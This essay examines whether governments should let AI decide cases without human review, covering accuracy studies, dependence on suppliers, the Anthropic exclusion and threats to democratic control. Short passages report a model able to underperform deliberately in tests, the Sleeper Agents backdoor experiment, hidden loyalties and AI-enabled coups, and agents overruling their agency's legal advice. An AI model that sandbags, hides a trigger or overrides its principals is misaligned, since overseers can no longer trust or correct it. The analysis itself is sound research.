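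An agent can also finish its task by doing something it had no authority to do. GPT-6 Astra has a better record in OpenAI's tests, but that doesn't guarantee it will stay within its authority. The café owner's city could tell its agent never to refund more than $100 without approval, but it would be safer to have the payment system reject any larger refund the agent attempts.

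## The argument for letting AI decide without human review

Reviewing every automated decision takes time and money, and reviewers often miss errors or add new ones. For some decisions it may be better to take the reviewer away. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. For some decisions, AI is more accurate and more consistent than officials.
2. Human review of those decisions adds little accuracy or reduces it.
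3. Review causes delay and cost, which harm applicants.
4. The agency can find and correct the remaining errors afterwards.

If a decision meets all four conditions, having people review each case produces more wrong outcomes and longer waits, so the agency should stop. The argument covers only these decisions, so examples of AI making other decisions badly don't refute it. The main disagreement is about how many decisions meet the conditions.

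### Whether AI decides better than officials

Officials often decide similar cases differently. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), reports that asylum outcomes vary enormously from judge to judge, even where courts assign cases at random and each judge should therefore get a similar mix of applicants.

Language models vary much less than human judges. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April lecture in which the law professor Eric Posner described one comparison. Judges and AI models had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges' answers were inconsistent and occasionally contained errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

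Consistent decisions can still be wrong, since a model that refused everybody would be perfectly consistent. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagree about legal questions much more than models do. It also cites results in which three models were each about 20 to 24 percentage points from the average human answer. A typical individual was roughly as far from the average, but one person's views would affect far fewer cases. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable, and the models appeared to favour governments and corporations, which would be a problem in a system that decides claims against a government.

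#### The bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence on accuracy. It covers American judges who decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, these judges may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again, so a model and a judge can be compared on the same measurable goal.

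The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They put too much weight on the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of a minor offense. In simulations, following the model could cut crime (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or cut jailing by up to 41.9%. It could also reduce racial disparities.

The central problem is that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge jails 30 of 100 defendants, and the model would have released ten of those 30. The court has no outcomes for those ten. Researchers could assume they would have behaved like released defendants of the same age and criminal record. But the judge may have jailed them because of something missing from the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom. In that case, the assumption makes the model look better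 than it is. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the problem by using the random assignment of cases to judges. If one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 70%, their defendants are alike on average. The extra people whom the lenient judge releases therefore show how similar people would have behaved if the strict judge had released them. This doesn't help with defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail, so the researchers had to simulate several possible outcomes for them.

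The study is good evidence that a well-built model can rank risk better than judges do, but not that any model in use does. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in a Wisconsin court, where a judge saw risk scores in some cases and not in others. The scores did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following them automatically would have been worse than leaving the judge to decide, largely because they recommended cash bail for more people who would not have offended. A language model also did worse than the judge, though it dated from 2024 or earlier.

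#### Current models on unemployment claims

In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) ran a test much closer to ordinary casework. They worked with Colorado's labour department to write 250 questions about unemployment claims and deliberately left critical facts out of 56% of them.

| System | Correct when the facts were complete | Correctly held back when facts were missing |
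|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied 68% of the incomplete claims, although none contained a disqualifying fact. Telling the systems to withhold a decision when information was missing helped, but it could also make them too cautious. With that instruction, GPT 5.2 correctly withheld a decision 90% of the time but decided only 68% of the complete cases correctly. The researchers got better results by splitting the work into steps. One AI agent listed the legal requirements, a second compared each with the file, and a third checked for gaps. This method scored 89% on both complete and incomplete cases.

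Newer models have replaced these and may do better, but an 11% error rate would mean 11,000 mistakes in 100,000 claims. There is no score for Colorado's own adjudicators on the same questions, so the test doesn't show whether they would make fewer mistakes.

Writing rulings was even harder for the models of 2025. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three models scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part of a Polish appeal board's entrance exam, but their highest-scoring written ruling earned only 37 out of 100. An AI examiner sometimes rated fatally flawed rulings as nearly passing, so an agency that replaces its human reviewers with a second model may miss serious errors.

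The first premise is therefore fairly secure when the rules are clear and the files are complete, but much weaker when someone has to notice what is missing or write a sound judgment.

### Whether review improves on AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments. To compare different tasks, they used a standard measure called Hedges' *g*, which is roughly:

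*g = (average score of one arrangement − average score of the other) ÷ typical spread of individual scores*

People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better alone (*g* = −0.23). According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were stronger but fell short of AI alone by 0.54 where AI was stronger. If scores typically vary by ten points, a *g* of −0.54 means adding a person lowers the score by about five points.

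Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update in *AutoAnalysis* limited to generative AI, covering 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong, but it is reassuring that the overall result matches the earlier one.

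Defenders of human review can truthfully say that people do better with AI than without it. But an agency deciding whether to keep the human reviewer needs to compare a person working with AI to AI alone, and only 171 of the update's 1,955 comparisons included a result for AI alone. The experiments also covered many ways of working together, and approving a finished decision was just one of them. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments may explain this.

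*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who could override a risk score. For the same number of releases, the judges' overrides increased misconduct before trial by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random.

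The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They seem to have made better use of information it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health or finances. A court could let only these judges override the score, but it could not identify them by seniority, because they had about as much experience as their colleagues. It would have to track the results of many decisions.

In Wisconsin, by contrast, the score alone would have done worse than the judge. An agency therefore has to test its own officials against its own system. Where the system is clearly better and reviewers have no information that it lacks, the evidence favours removing human review.

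### Waiting times and later corrections

Delay harms people with no income, but the official's decision may cause little of that delay. Afane and colleagues identify fact-finding as the bottleneck that overwhelmed unemployment offices during the pandemic. If about 86% of the VA's average 81-day wait is spent on evidence and notices, removing the decision stage would save only about 11 days. But when the agency already holds all the records for a renewal, waiting for an official may be the whole delay.

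Caputo argues that checking a system after the fact can also be cheaper than checking each case, since one audit can cover many decisions. However, later correction works only if someone notices the error and the agency can still undo the harm. Applicants have a reason to complain about a wrong refusal but not about a wrong approval. If a family loses its flat while payments are suspended, backdating the benefit won't recover the flat.

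The selective labels problem applies here too. If refused applicants don't appeal, the agency may never learn which of them it should have approved. It could approve a small random sample of the people its model would refuse and track the outcomes, which might be acceptable for small business grants but not for gun licences.

### What "accurate" means

Even with perfect records, people can disagree about which system is more accurate. Suppose a tax authority checks 1,000 café owners, of whom 30% under-report their income, and 1,000 employees, of whom 10% do. Its model treats the groups equally in one sense, since it catches 80% of the under-reporters and wrongly flags 10% of the honest people in each:

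*café owners: 240 under-reporters and 70 honest people flagged, so 23% of those flagged are honest*

*employees: 80 under-reporters and 90 honest people flagged, so 53% of those flagged are honest*

The authority could flag fewer employees to bring those percentages together, but it would then catch a smaller share of those who under-report. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that, except in highly unusual circumstances, no model can satisfy both standards of fairness unless the groups have the same underlying rate. Choosing a threshold is also a value judgement, because a lower one catches more offenders but burdens more innocent people.

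A supporter of automation can reply that officials make the same choices without admitting it. A bail judge who jails more people is accepting more unnecessary detention in return for less crime. With software, someone has to write the threshold down, and a legislature can then debate it. This is a good reply when people agree on a measure and argue only about the threshold, but it fails when they disagree about what a good outcome is, because they then have no agreed standard for judging the system.

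### Losses hidden by an average

An improvement in the total can leave a small group much worse off. The figures below are illustrative.

| Applicants | Number | Wrong decisions by officials | Wrong decisions by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ordinary records | 9,500 | 475 (5%) | 190 (2%) |
| With unusual records | 500 | 25 (5%) | 100 (20%) |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 290 |

AI makes 42% fewer errors than officials overall but four times as many for people with unusual records, such as refugees without birth certificates. Sending those 500 people to officials would leave only 215 errors in total (190 by AI and 25 by officials) if the software can identify unusual records. In Colorado's test, the systems usually failed to detect even that a critical fact was missing, so it would be safer for an agency to define the exceptions itself and test whether the software finds them.

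### Good test results and new conditions

A model can pass a test by learning something other than what the agency wanted. Suppose a grants office trains a model on past awards, and the eligible applicants in those records usually wrote clear letters. The model learns to reward clear letters. It scores well when tested on other past applications, because the eligible applicants usually wrote clearly in those too. Then ineligible applicants start using chatbots to write clear letters, and the model approves them.

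Officials use shortcuts too, as the bail judges did with the current charge. But different officials use different ones, so a change in applicants' behaviour is less likely to mislead them all. An agency can reduce the risk by having people decide a random sample of new cases and comparing the results.

Good results in repeated testing are weaker evidence about a very capable model than about a simple scoring formula, because the model may be able to underperform deliberately, as GPT-6 Astra could in some of OpenAI's tests. It may never do so on a benefit claim, even if it has that ability.

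### The claim to a human decision

Some people think applicants are owed a human decision even if it is less accurate. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it accurately predicted what a good judge would decide. Its prediction would come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts, rather than from the reasons that would persuade the judge.

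*What is it like to be a Judge* argues that a judge remains the same accountable person throughout her career, whereas an agency may have replaced the model that made a decision by the time an appeal begins.

The disagreement over letting AI decide is partly about mercy. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already considered. How sympathetic the defendant seemed slightly influenced the judges but not the model, which followed precedent. Most people would want parking fines decided the way the model decided, but fewer would want that for prison sentences. Posner wants people to decide close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

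The best reply is that routine review often doesn't provide what these writers value. An official who spends three minutes approving a refusal has hardly considered the applicant's reasons. Many applicants would also prefer a correct answer from a computer to a mistaken one from a person, and an agency could let them choose.

These replies are convincing for arithmetic and fixed rules, but less so when the state judges someone's character or takes away something irreplaceable. The person then has a reasonable claim to be heard by someone who can be persuaded and must answer for the result. Greater accuracy from AI would not remove that claim, though honouring it would mean giving up more accuracy.

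### Renewing a licence on fixed criteria

Suppose a taxi driver can renew her licence if she has paid the fee, passed a medical examination and has no new convictions. All four premises hold because each condition has a right answer, a reviewer would add almost nothing, she could lose work while waiting, and she could easily show if her medical record was out of date. The agency should let software renew the licence if the law permits it.

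This success is less impressive than it seems, because the task hardly needs AI. Afane and colleagues note that even the legal expert systems of the 1980s handled fixed tests well, such as whether someone had worked for 20 weeks. A language model might help read a scanned medical certificate, but a few written rules are enough for the rest.

### Choosing a tax return to audit

Choosing which tax returns to audit is a matter of prediction, which suits a statistical model. If the model flags a return and the flag only puts it in an auditor's queue, no official needs to approve the flag, because the auditor examines the evidence before the taxpayer owes anything. If the flag also freezes the taxpayer's refund, someone should check it first, because it is then a decision about her money.

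The harder problem is what the model should look for. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that this choice can itself lead to discrimination. Compare two returns:

*return A: 60% chance of a $500 error, so an expected $300*

*return B: 10% chance of a $20,000 error, so an expected $2,000*

A model designed to find the tax returns most likely to contain errors may select one from a low-paid worker who misunderstood a tax credit. A model designed to recover the most money may select a different return. Both models can be accurate, so senior officials should openly decide which goal to pursue.

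Past audits can also bias the model. If auditors used to concentrate on restaurants, the records will contain many errors from restaurants and few from businesses that were rarely checked. The model will send auditors back to restaurants, and the errors they find there will seem to confirm that choice. Auditing some returns at random breaks this cycle. The argument for letting AI decide without human review therefore also holds for choosing whom to audit, as long as some audits are random and no penalties are automatic.

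### Removing a child from a family

Allegheny County's child-welfare scores only help staff decide which families to investigate. Letting such a system decide whether to remove a child would be very different, and nearly every step of the argument for letting AI decide without human review fails in that case.

The agency would need to know whether removal would be better for the child than staying at home with support. A risk score predicts only what might happen at home. Once the child has left, nobody can observe what would have happened there, and if the child stays, abuse may remain hidden. No later event shows whether the decision was right, as a missed court date does in a bail case. People also disagree about how much risk justifies breaking up a family.

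A social worker who visits a family may learn things that aren't in any database, such as whether a grandmother can move in. If a child is wrongly removed, a later correction can return her home, but she will still have spent a year away. Parents and children also have about as strong a claim as anyone to have a human make the decision.

The argument's only strong premise is that human review takes time, and a child in danger may need help tonight. But software can send a social worker to the most urgent home first without deciding whether the child stays there.

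### Automating approvals and leaving refusals to people

An agency could let software approve applications and send everything else to an official, so that a person would consider every application before it was refused. In Colorado's test, this would have sent an official all 94 of the incomplete claims that Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied without justification. But the model declined to decide on only about 11 of the 139 incomplete claims, which leaves about 34 that it would have approved without enough evidence.

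Wrong approvals cost money, and recipients have no reason to report them. A simple calculation shows when it is worth having someone check approvals:

*value of checking one approval = share that are wrong × share of errors the reviewer catches × loss per error*

Suppose 1% of approvals are wrong, each error costs $3,000, and a reviewer catches 40% of the errors. Checking an approval then saves $12 on average, so if the check takes $15 of an official's time, the agency should skip it. VA's software for survivors' benefits already makes decisions without human review, but its improper payments averaged at least $330 per automated decision. A reviewer who prevented 40% of those losses would save about $130 a claim, so a brief check might well pay for itself there, though correcting the software's faulty rules could save more.

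The formula doesn't work for approvals that endanger other people, such as a licence for a dangerous security guard, because the people at risk never applied for anything and can't appeal. Humans should review these approvals as well as refusals.

This approach also has less visible drawbacks. Applicants with foreign qualifications or incomplete records will keep going to the slower human queue, while everyone else gets an answer in minutes. Officials who see only the cases that software would not approve may start to assume that something is wrong with every applicant. An agency could guard against this by mixing some straightforward applications into the queue without marking them.

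Finally, an approval can hurt the person who receives it. Afane and colleagues point out that agencies may later demand overpaid benefits back, when the recipient has probably spent the money. An agency that automates approvals could promise not to reclaim money from people who answered its questions honestly. The agency would then pay for its software's mistakes, which would give it a good reason to look for them.

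## Dependence on AI and the loss of the ability to take decisions back

A government agency's use of software to decide cases is reversible if the agency could switch the system off tomorrow and still decide cases lawfully and on time. Otherwise the agency depends on the system, even though the government can still announce that officials will decide cases again.

An office that decides claims quickly can still fail the test. It could clear its claims in a week by refusing all the doubtful ones, but many of those refusals would be unlawful.

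Suppose an unemployment office receives 10,000 claims a month and each official can decide 100, so it needs 100 officials to work without software. It automates the decisions, keeps some of the officials, and then loses the software. Replacements take six months to train, after which the office has 120 officials.

*backlog after six months = 6 × (10,000 − 100 × officials kept)*

*further months to clear it = backlog ÷ (12,000 − 10,000)*

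| Officials kept | Backlog after six months | Further months to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6,000 | 3 |
| 60 | 24,000 | 12 |
| 30 | 42,000 | 21 |

An office that kept 30 officials would need 27 months to return to normal, even if it could hire everyone it wanted on the first day.

### Fading skills and departing staff

The calculation assumes that the remaining officials can still decide 100 claims a month. Research on other occupations gives some reason to doubt this, though none of it concerns government officials.

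The closest case is an accounting firm that stopped using software for tracking clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe how the accountants' loss of skill became apparent when the software was removed. In a later paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), they argue that staff and managers may both fail to notice such a loss while the software is in use.

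Doctors may lose skill after they start working with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

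Some skills last longer than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their ability to control the plane by hand had mostly survived, but many struggled to track its position and recognise instrument failures. If casework is similar, an official who returns to deciding claims might remember how to fill in the forms but be slow to notice a missing record.

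An agency can also lose the people who understand its AI. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, lost about 40% of its IT staff and 80% of its executives in 2025, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). MeriTalk reports that those who left included 63 people working on AI in the agency's research and statistics group. Many of the departing employees were experienced and had institutional knowledge, according to the *Snapshot Report* (2026) from TIGTA, the IRS's inspector general.

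In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that these cuts left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support or develop AI tools, and that it had no workforce plan to fix this. The case shows that an agency can keep using AI after many of the people who could repair it have left. It is not evidence that automation erodes skills, because the administration's cuts caused the loss. The IRS listed 126 active AI uses in June 2025, but GAO found the list incomplete, and an agency can't check whether it could manage without a system it hasn't listed.

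### Procedures and caseloads that fit the machine

Managers can make AI a routine part of the work long before it makes any decisions. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes a US official who refuses to look at any work that staff haven't run through AI at least once. The official wants them to learn a new skill, which is reasonable, but employees who join under this rule may never practise working without AI.

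Legislation can make a system even harder to remove. If Australia switched off the tool that sets aged-care funding, its assessors might have the skill to set the funding themselves but no legal power to do it until someone changed the rules.

Caseloads can also grow to match what software can handle. Robodebt is the clearest government example, because the government planned to send far more notices than its staff could have checked.

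The models that screen US Medicare claims for fraud are weaker evidence of dependence, because the claims would arrive with or without them. If the models failed, Medicare could go back to investigating a small sample, though more fraud would get through. An unemployment office could not cut back as easily, because it must give every claimant a decision.

### What the supplier holds

An agency that buys AI may not own what it needs to continue without the supplier. Collins (2026) explains in *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report* that some agencies buy AI as a continuing service rather than acquiring the software. When the contract ends, the agency can lose the model, and possibly the instructions and test results its staff developed for it, unless the contract lets the agency keep them.

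US agencies are not well prepared to negotiate those terms. Officials told GAO that they had difficulty getting technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals and that AI costs were hard to understand (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026). Four agencies, including the departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs, were not systematically recording what they learned from earlier purchases because their policies did not require it. The lessons they could have shared include contract terms on data rights and testing, according to HSToday.

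Low initial prices can hide the risk of dependence. Federal agencies first got access to Anthropic's AI model Claude under a government-wide deal with favourable rates, many of them temporary. An agency might adopt a model while it is cheap, rewrite its procedures around it and discover the full price only after it has become expensive to stop using the model.

### The order to remove Anthropic's products

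In February 2026 the US government unintentionally tested how quickly it could stop using an AI supplier. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed six months for agencies such as the Defense Department that used it at various levels, according to Fortune (2026).

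Civilian departments told staff to stop using Claude within days. Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reports that the departments of State, Treasury and Health and Human Services had done so by 2 March. The State Department switched its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Nextgov/FCW's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026) reports that the replacement's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. Staff who had built custom assistants on Claude had until 6 March to switch to an alternative.

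A general chatbot is probably the easiest kind of AI to replace, because staff can type the same question into a different model. The Defense Department had built Claude into Maven, its main platform for organising intelligence, and it took more than seven months to stop using Anthropic's products. On 5 October, over a month after its deadline, it confirmed to the BBC that it had stopped. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed "these things are not just plug and play".

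The accounts of the move conflict. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources said the department was still using Claude for intelligence and military operations in the week before it announced the end of that use. Some officials had worried about switching to other tools, and the US was fighting Iran for part of this time, so the delay can't be attributed to technical difficulty alone.

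Michael, who had an interest in presenting the transition as a success, called it "great" and said some users preferred the new models. He also told Vincent that relying on one model, whichever company made it, had been a mistake. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that by May the department had agreed to use products from eight other companies in its classified systems.

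The courts have since blocked the civilian ban but left the Defense Department able to exclude Anthropic. A federal judge in California blocked the ban on 26 March, and the General Services Administration, which runs government-wide purchasing, restored Anthropic to its lists. On 27 August the judge ruled that the president's order and one of the Defense Department's two designations of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" were unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism. But a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. It was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive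 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it.

The episode shows that the US government can replace one AI supplier, quickly for chatbots and slowly for AI built into other systems. It provides much less evidence about whether the government can take decisions back from AI, because the departments known to have replaced Claude moved to other companies' models. None had to show that its staff could do the work without AI.

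In June, when the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, the company disabled both for all customers for 18 days. The models were only three days old, so few users could have come to depend on them. A benefits office that lost an established model the same way would have had no time to find a replacement.

### Gradual disempowerment

An agency that can't manage without AI has a practical problem. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a political one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose influence over their own governments without any AI rebelling and without anyone planning it:

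1. States serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and these people can strike, resign or refuse to cooperate.
2. AI will be able to do most of this work, often better and more cheaply.
3. Governments and companies that hold back will fall behind their rivals, so they will adopt AI even if they see the danger.
4. Once states need people less, people have less leverage, and formal rights such as voting won't fully make up for it.

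Pensioners seem to contradict the first premise, since they do little paid work yet democracies spend heavily on them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners have working children and live in states that depend on other people's labour, so they don't show what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone's labour.

Oil states offer a better comparison, because their governments can fund themselves from oil instead of taxing people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that growing resource income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. The comparison therefore gives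 the argument some support in countries with weak institutions but little in countries with strong ones.

The third premise is less convincing for a benefits office than for an army or a company, because a country is not endangered when its neighbour processes housing claims faster. Pressure to cut costs may have a similar effect, but voters can decide to pay for officials, and a government has no similar choice about whether it has rivals.

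Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Voting gives people power only while officials carry out the winners' lawful decisions and voters can find out what the government is doing. If both conditions hold, people may not need the threat of a strike.

### Orders that nobody is there to refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine deliberate seizures of power. They point out that leaders have always needed many other people to carry out an illegal plan, and some of those people refuse. If AI replaces the people who would carry out the plan, a leader needs to persuade far fewer people.

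Suppose a minister wants the tax agency to audit everyone who donated to the opposition. If the plan needs 20 officials and each has a 10% chance of refusing or telling a journalist, then:

*chance that nobody objects = 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%*

If AI agents select the returns and write the letters, and only two officials need to know, there is an 81% chance that neither will object. A thousand agents running on the same model add little protection, because they will tend to comply or refuse together.

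The formula overestimates officials, because they take cues from each other and an objection may achieve nothing, as Colleen Taylor found when she raised concerns about Robodebt inside the department. But people who object can testify later, and an inquiry learns a great deal from them.

Davidson and colleagues also worry about hidden loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve a particular person or group in ways that ordinary tests miss. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that something similar is technically possible. They trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. The researchers planted this behaviour themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that any government's model has a hidden loyalty.

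A loyalty trained into a model before delivery would work even if the supplier had no access afterward, so a buyer has to test for it separately from secret access. The Defense Department at first justified excluding Anthropic partly by claiming that the company kept a "backdoor" into its models after delivery. It later abandoned the claim, and the judge in California found that Anthropic had no such access, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

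### AI that refuses illegal instructions

If AI replaces officials who could refuse illegal orders, developers could build it to refuse them too. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. The researchers consider this especially important for agents that exercise government power. The tax agency's agents would then reject the minister's instruction to audit opposition donors.

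That instruction is an easy case. Robodebt was harder, because the department went ahead despite its lawyers' warnings. An agent that accepted the department's view of the law would have sent the notices. One that reached its own view might have stopped them. But an agent that overrules its agency's legal advice will sometimes be wrong, and a wrong refusal can stop lawful payments. In unclear cases, the agent would do better to pause and send the question to someone outside the chain of command, such as an independent lawyer or a court.

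Blycha and colleagues propose checking AI agents from outside the model. They would register each agent to a legally responsible person and test its actions against machine-readable legal rules as it works. The design would make it possible to trace afterwards both that person's authority over the agent and the agent's permission to act. They leave open whether it works in practice, among other questions.

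The appeals court's ruling on Anthropic creates another obstacle. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence the government relied on. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and the company had complained that a possible operation would breach its terms. The court accepted that the Department of War could reasonably fear a refusal during a military operation, even though the company had no hostile intent. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warn that the ruling could discourage developers from building safeguards.

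Agencies might therefore treat a model's willingness to refuse as a defect. But Anthropic had objected to uses that the department considered lawful, while a law-following agent would refuse only unlawful ones. A department that asks for AI for "all lawful purposes" has no obvious reason to object to such refusals in principle, though it would probably object to anyone else deciding what is lawful.

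### Elections, courts and slow adoption

Critics can reply that governments still face elections, courts and rival agencies. The Anthropic case partly supports them, since a judge blocked a presidential order within a month and a federal agency obeyed her. But the appeals court deferred to the government on national security, and an Australian court did not declare Robodebt's averaging unlawful until 2019. Courts also rely on agencies to carry out their orders. If AI agents do most of an agency's work, it matters whether they follow a court order when their managers tell them not to.

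Adoption is also slow and uneven. A US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems, partly because the Defense Department's internal platform couldn't run agents. But FedTech cites a GAO finding that generative AI use at 11 agencies grew ninefold between 2023 and 2024. Slow adoption weakens Davidson and colleagues' warning for now, because an illegal plan still needs many officials to carry it out. It weakens Kulveit and colleagues' argument less, because they expect the loss of influence to be gradual.

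Governments have also absorbed automation before. When computers took over calculations and record-keeping, officials moved on to other work. Officials may have less work to move to this time, because language models can already attempt much of the reading and writing that earlier computers left to them. Governments did not keep the ability to reverse the earlier automation. The IRS is using AI to rewrite code written in a 60-year-old programming language, so its earlier software was evidently very hard to replace.

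### What would count as evidence

Agencies could settle part of the dispute over lost skills by temporarily switching AI systems off. A benefits department could choose a few offices at random, have them work without AI for two weeks a year, and compare their waiting times and successful appeals with those of other offices. If these offices still did as well as the others after several years of automation, the worry would look exaggerated. If they got slower or less accurate each year, the department would know before an emergency how many officials it had to keep.

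Testing Kulveit and colleagues' argument would take decades of evidence. It would gain support if governments that came to rely less on taxes from work also became less responsive to voters, for example by cutting benefits that most people wanted to keep. If people without jobs kept their benefits and legal rights as wages became a smaller part of the economy, that would count against the argument, especially if it happened in countries with weaker courts.

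Davidson and colleagues' concern is easier to test now. In a simulation, investigators could give an agency's AI agents and a group of its officials the same realistic but plainly illegal instructions and count how many of each refuse. If the agents refused at least as often as the officials, the case for keeping officials as a safeguard would be weaker, provided the agency's leaders couldn't replace the model with a more obedient one.

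## Audits, registers and appeals as checks on automated decisions

When software wrongly refuses someone a benefit, she receives it only after somebody finds out that the agency used software, shows that the software was wrong, and gets the agency to correct the decision. Registers and notices help people find out about the software, assessments and audits help them show the error, and appeals help them get the decision corrected.

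### Finding out that an agency used a system

An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems that a government uses. The Dutch register has over 1,300 entries, each with the algorithm's purpose and a point of contact, according to the OECD. The UK's has 131 records, which also name who is responsible for each algorithm and describe its risks and how the agency has addressed them. The totals may differ because of what each government counts and how fully its agencies report, so they aren't a reliable comparison of how many algorithms each government uses.

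Claimants can learn from a register that a benefits office scores claims for fraud, but they need individual notices to learn whether a score affected their own cases. French law requires agencies to tell people about algorithmic decisions that affect them and to explain those decisions.

In the OECD's survey, which covers 2023 and 2024, 25 of 36 countries had neither an open register of government algorithms nor a law or standard on algorithmic transparency. Six (17%) had a register and 11 had a law or standard. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than one in five of 135 countries worldwide require disclosure of the government's own systems.

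A register also omits any AI use that agencies don't report. Among OECD countries, only Australia, Canada and Estonia require agencies to report their AI uses to a central internal list. Another ten have lists to which agencies can contribute voluntarily, and the OECD questions whether registers built on voluntary reports are complete.

A legal duty to publish AI uses doesn't guarantee a complete list either. The US Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports lending to small firms, had used machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the agency published its first list of AI uses in March 2026, more than three years after Congress required annual publication. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that by September the SBA's inspector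 general had found that a newer loan-fraud detection pilot was missing from the list. A business owner whose loan the pilot flagged could not have learned about the pilot from the list.

### Canada's impact levels

Governments can look for faults before a system affects anyone. In the OECD survey, 14 of 36 countries (39%) required a risk assessment before deployment. In Canada, the assessment result also determines whether software may decide a case by itself.

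Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a federal department answers 65 questions about the system's risks and 41 about its safeguards. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points and the safeguard questions up to 77. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their points, the department takes 15% off the risk score. The final percentage puts the system in one of four levels. The table shows what each level required in the 2023 version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

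| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
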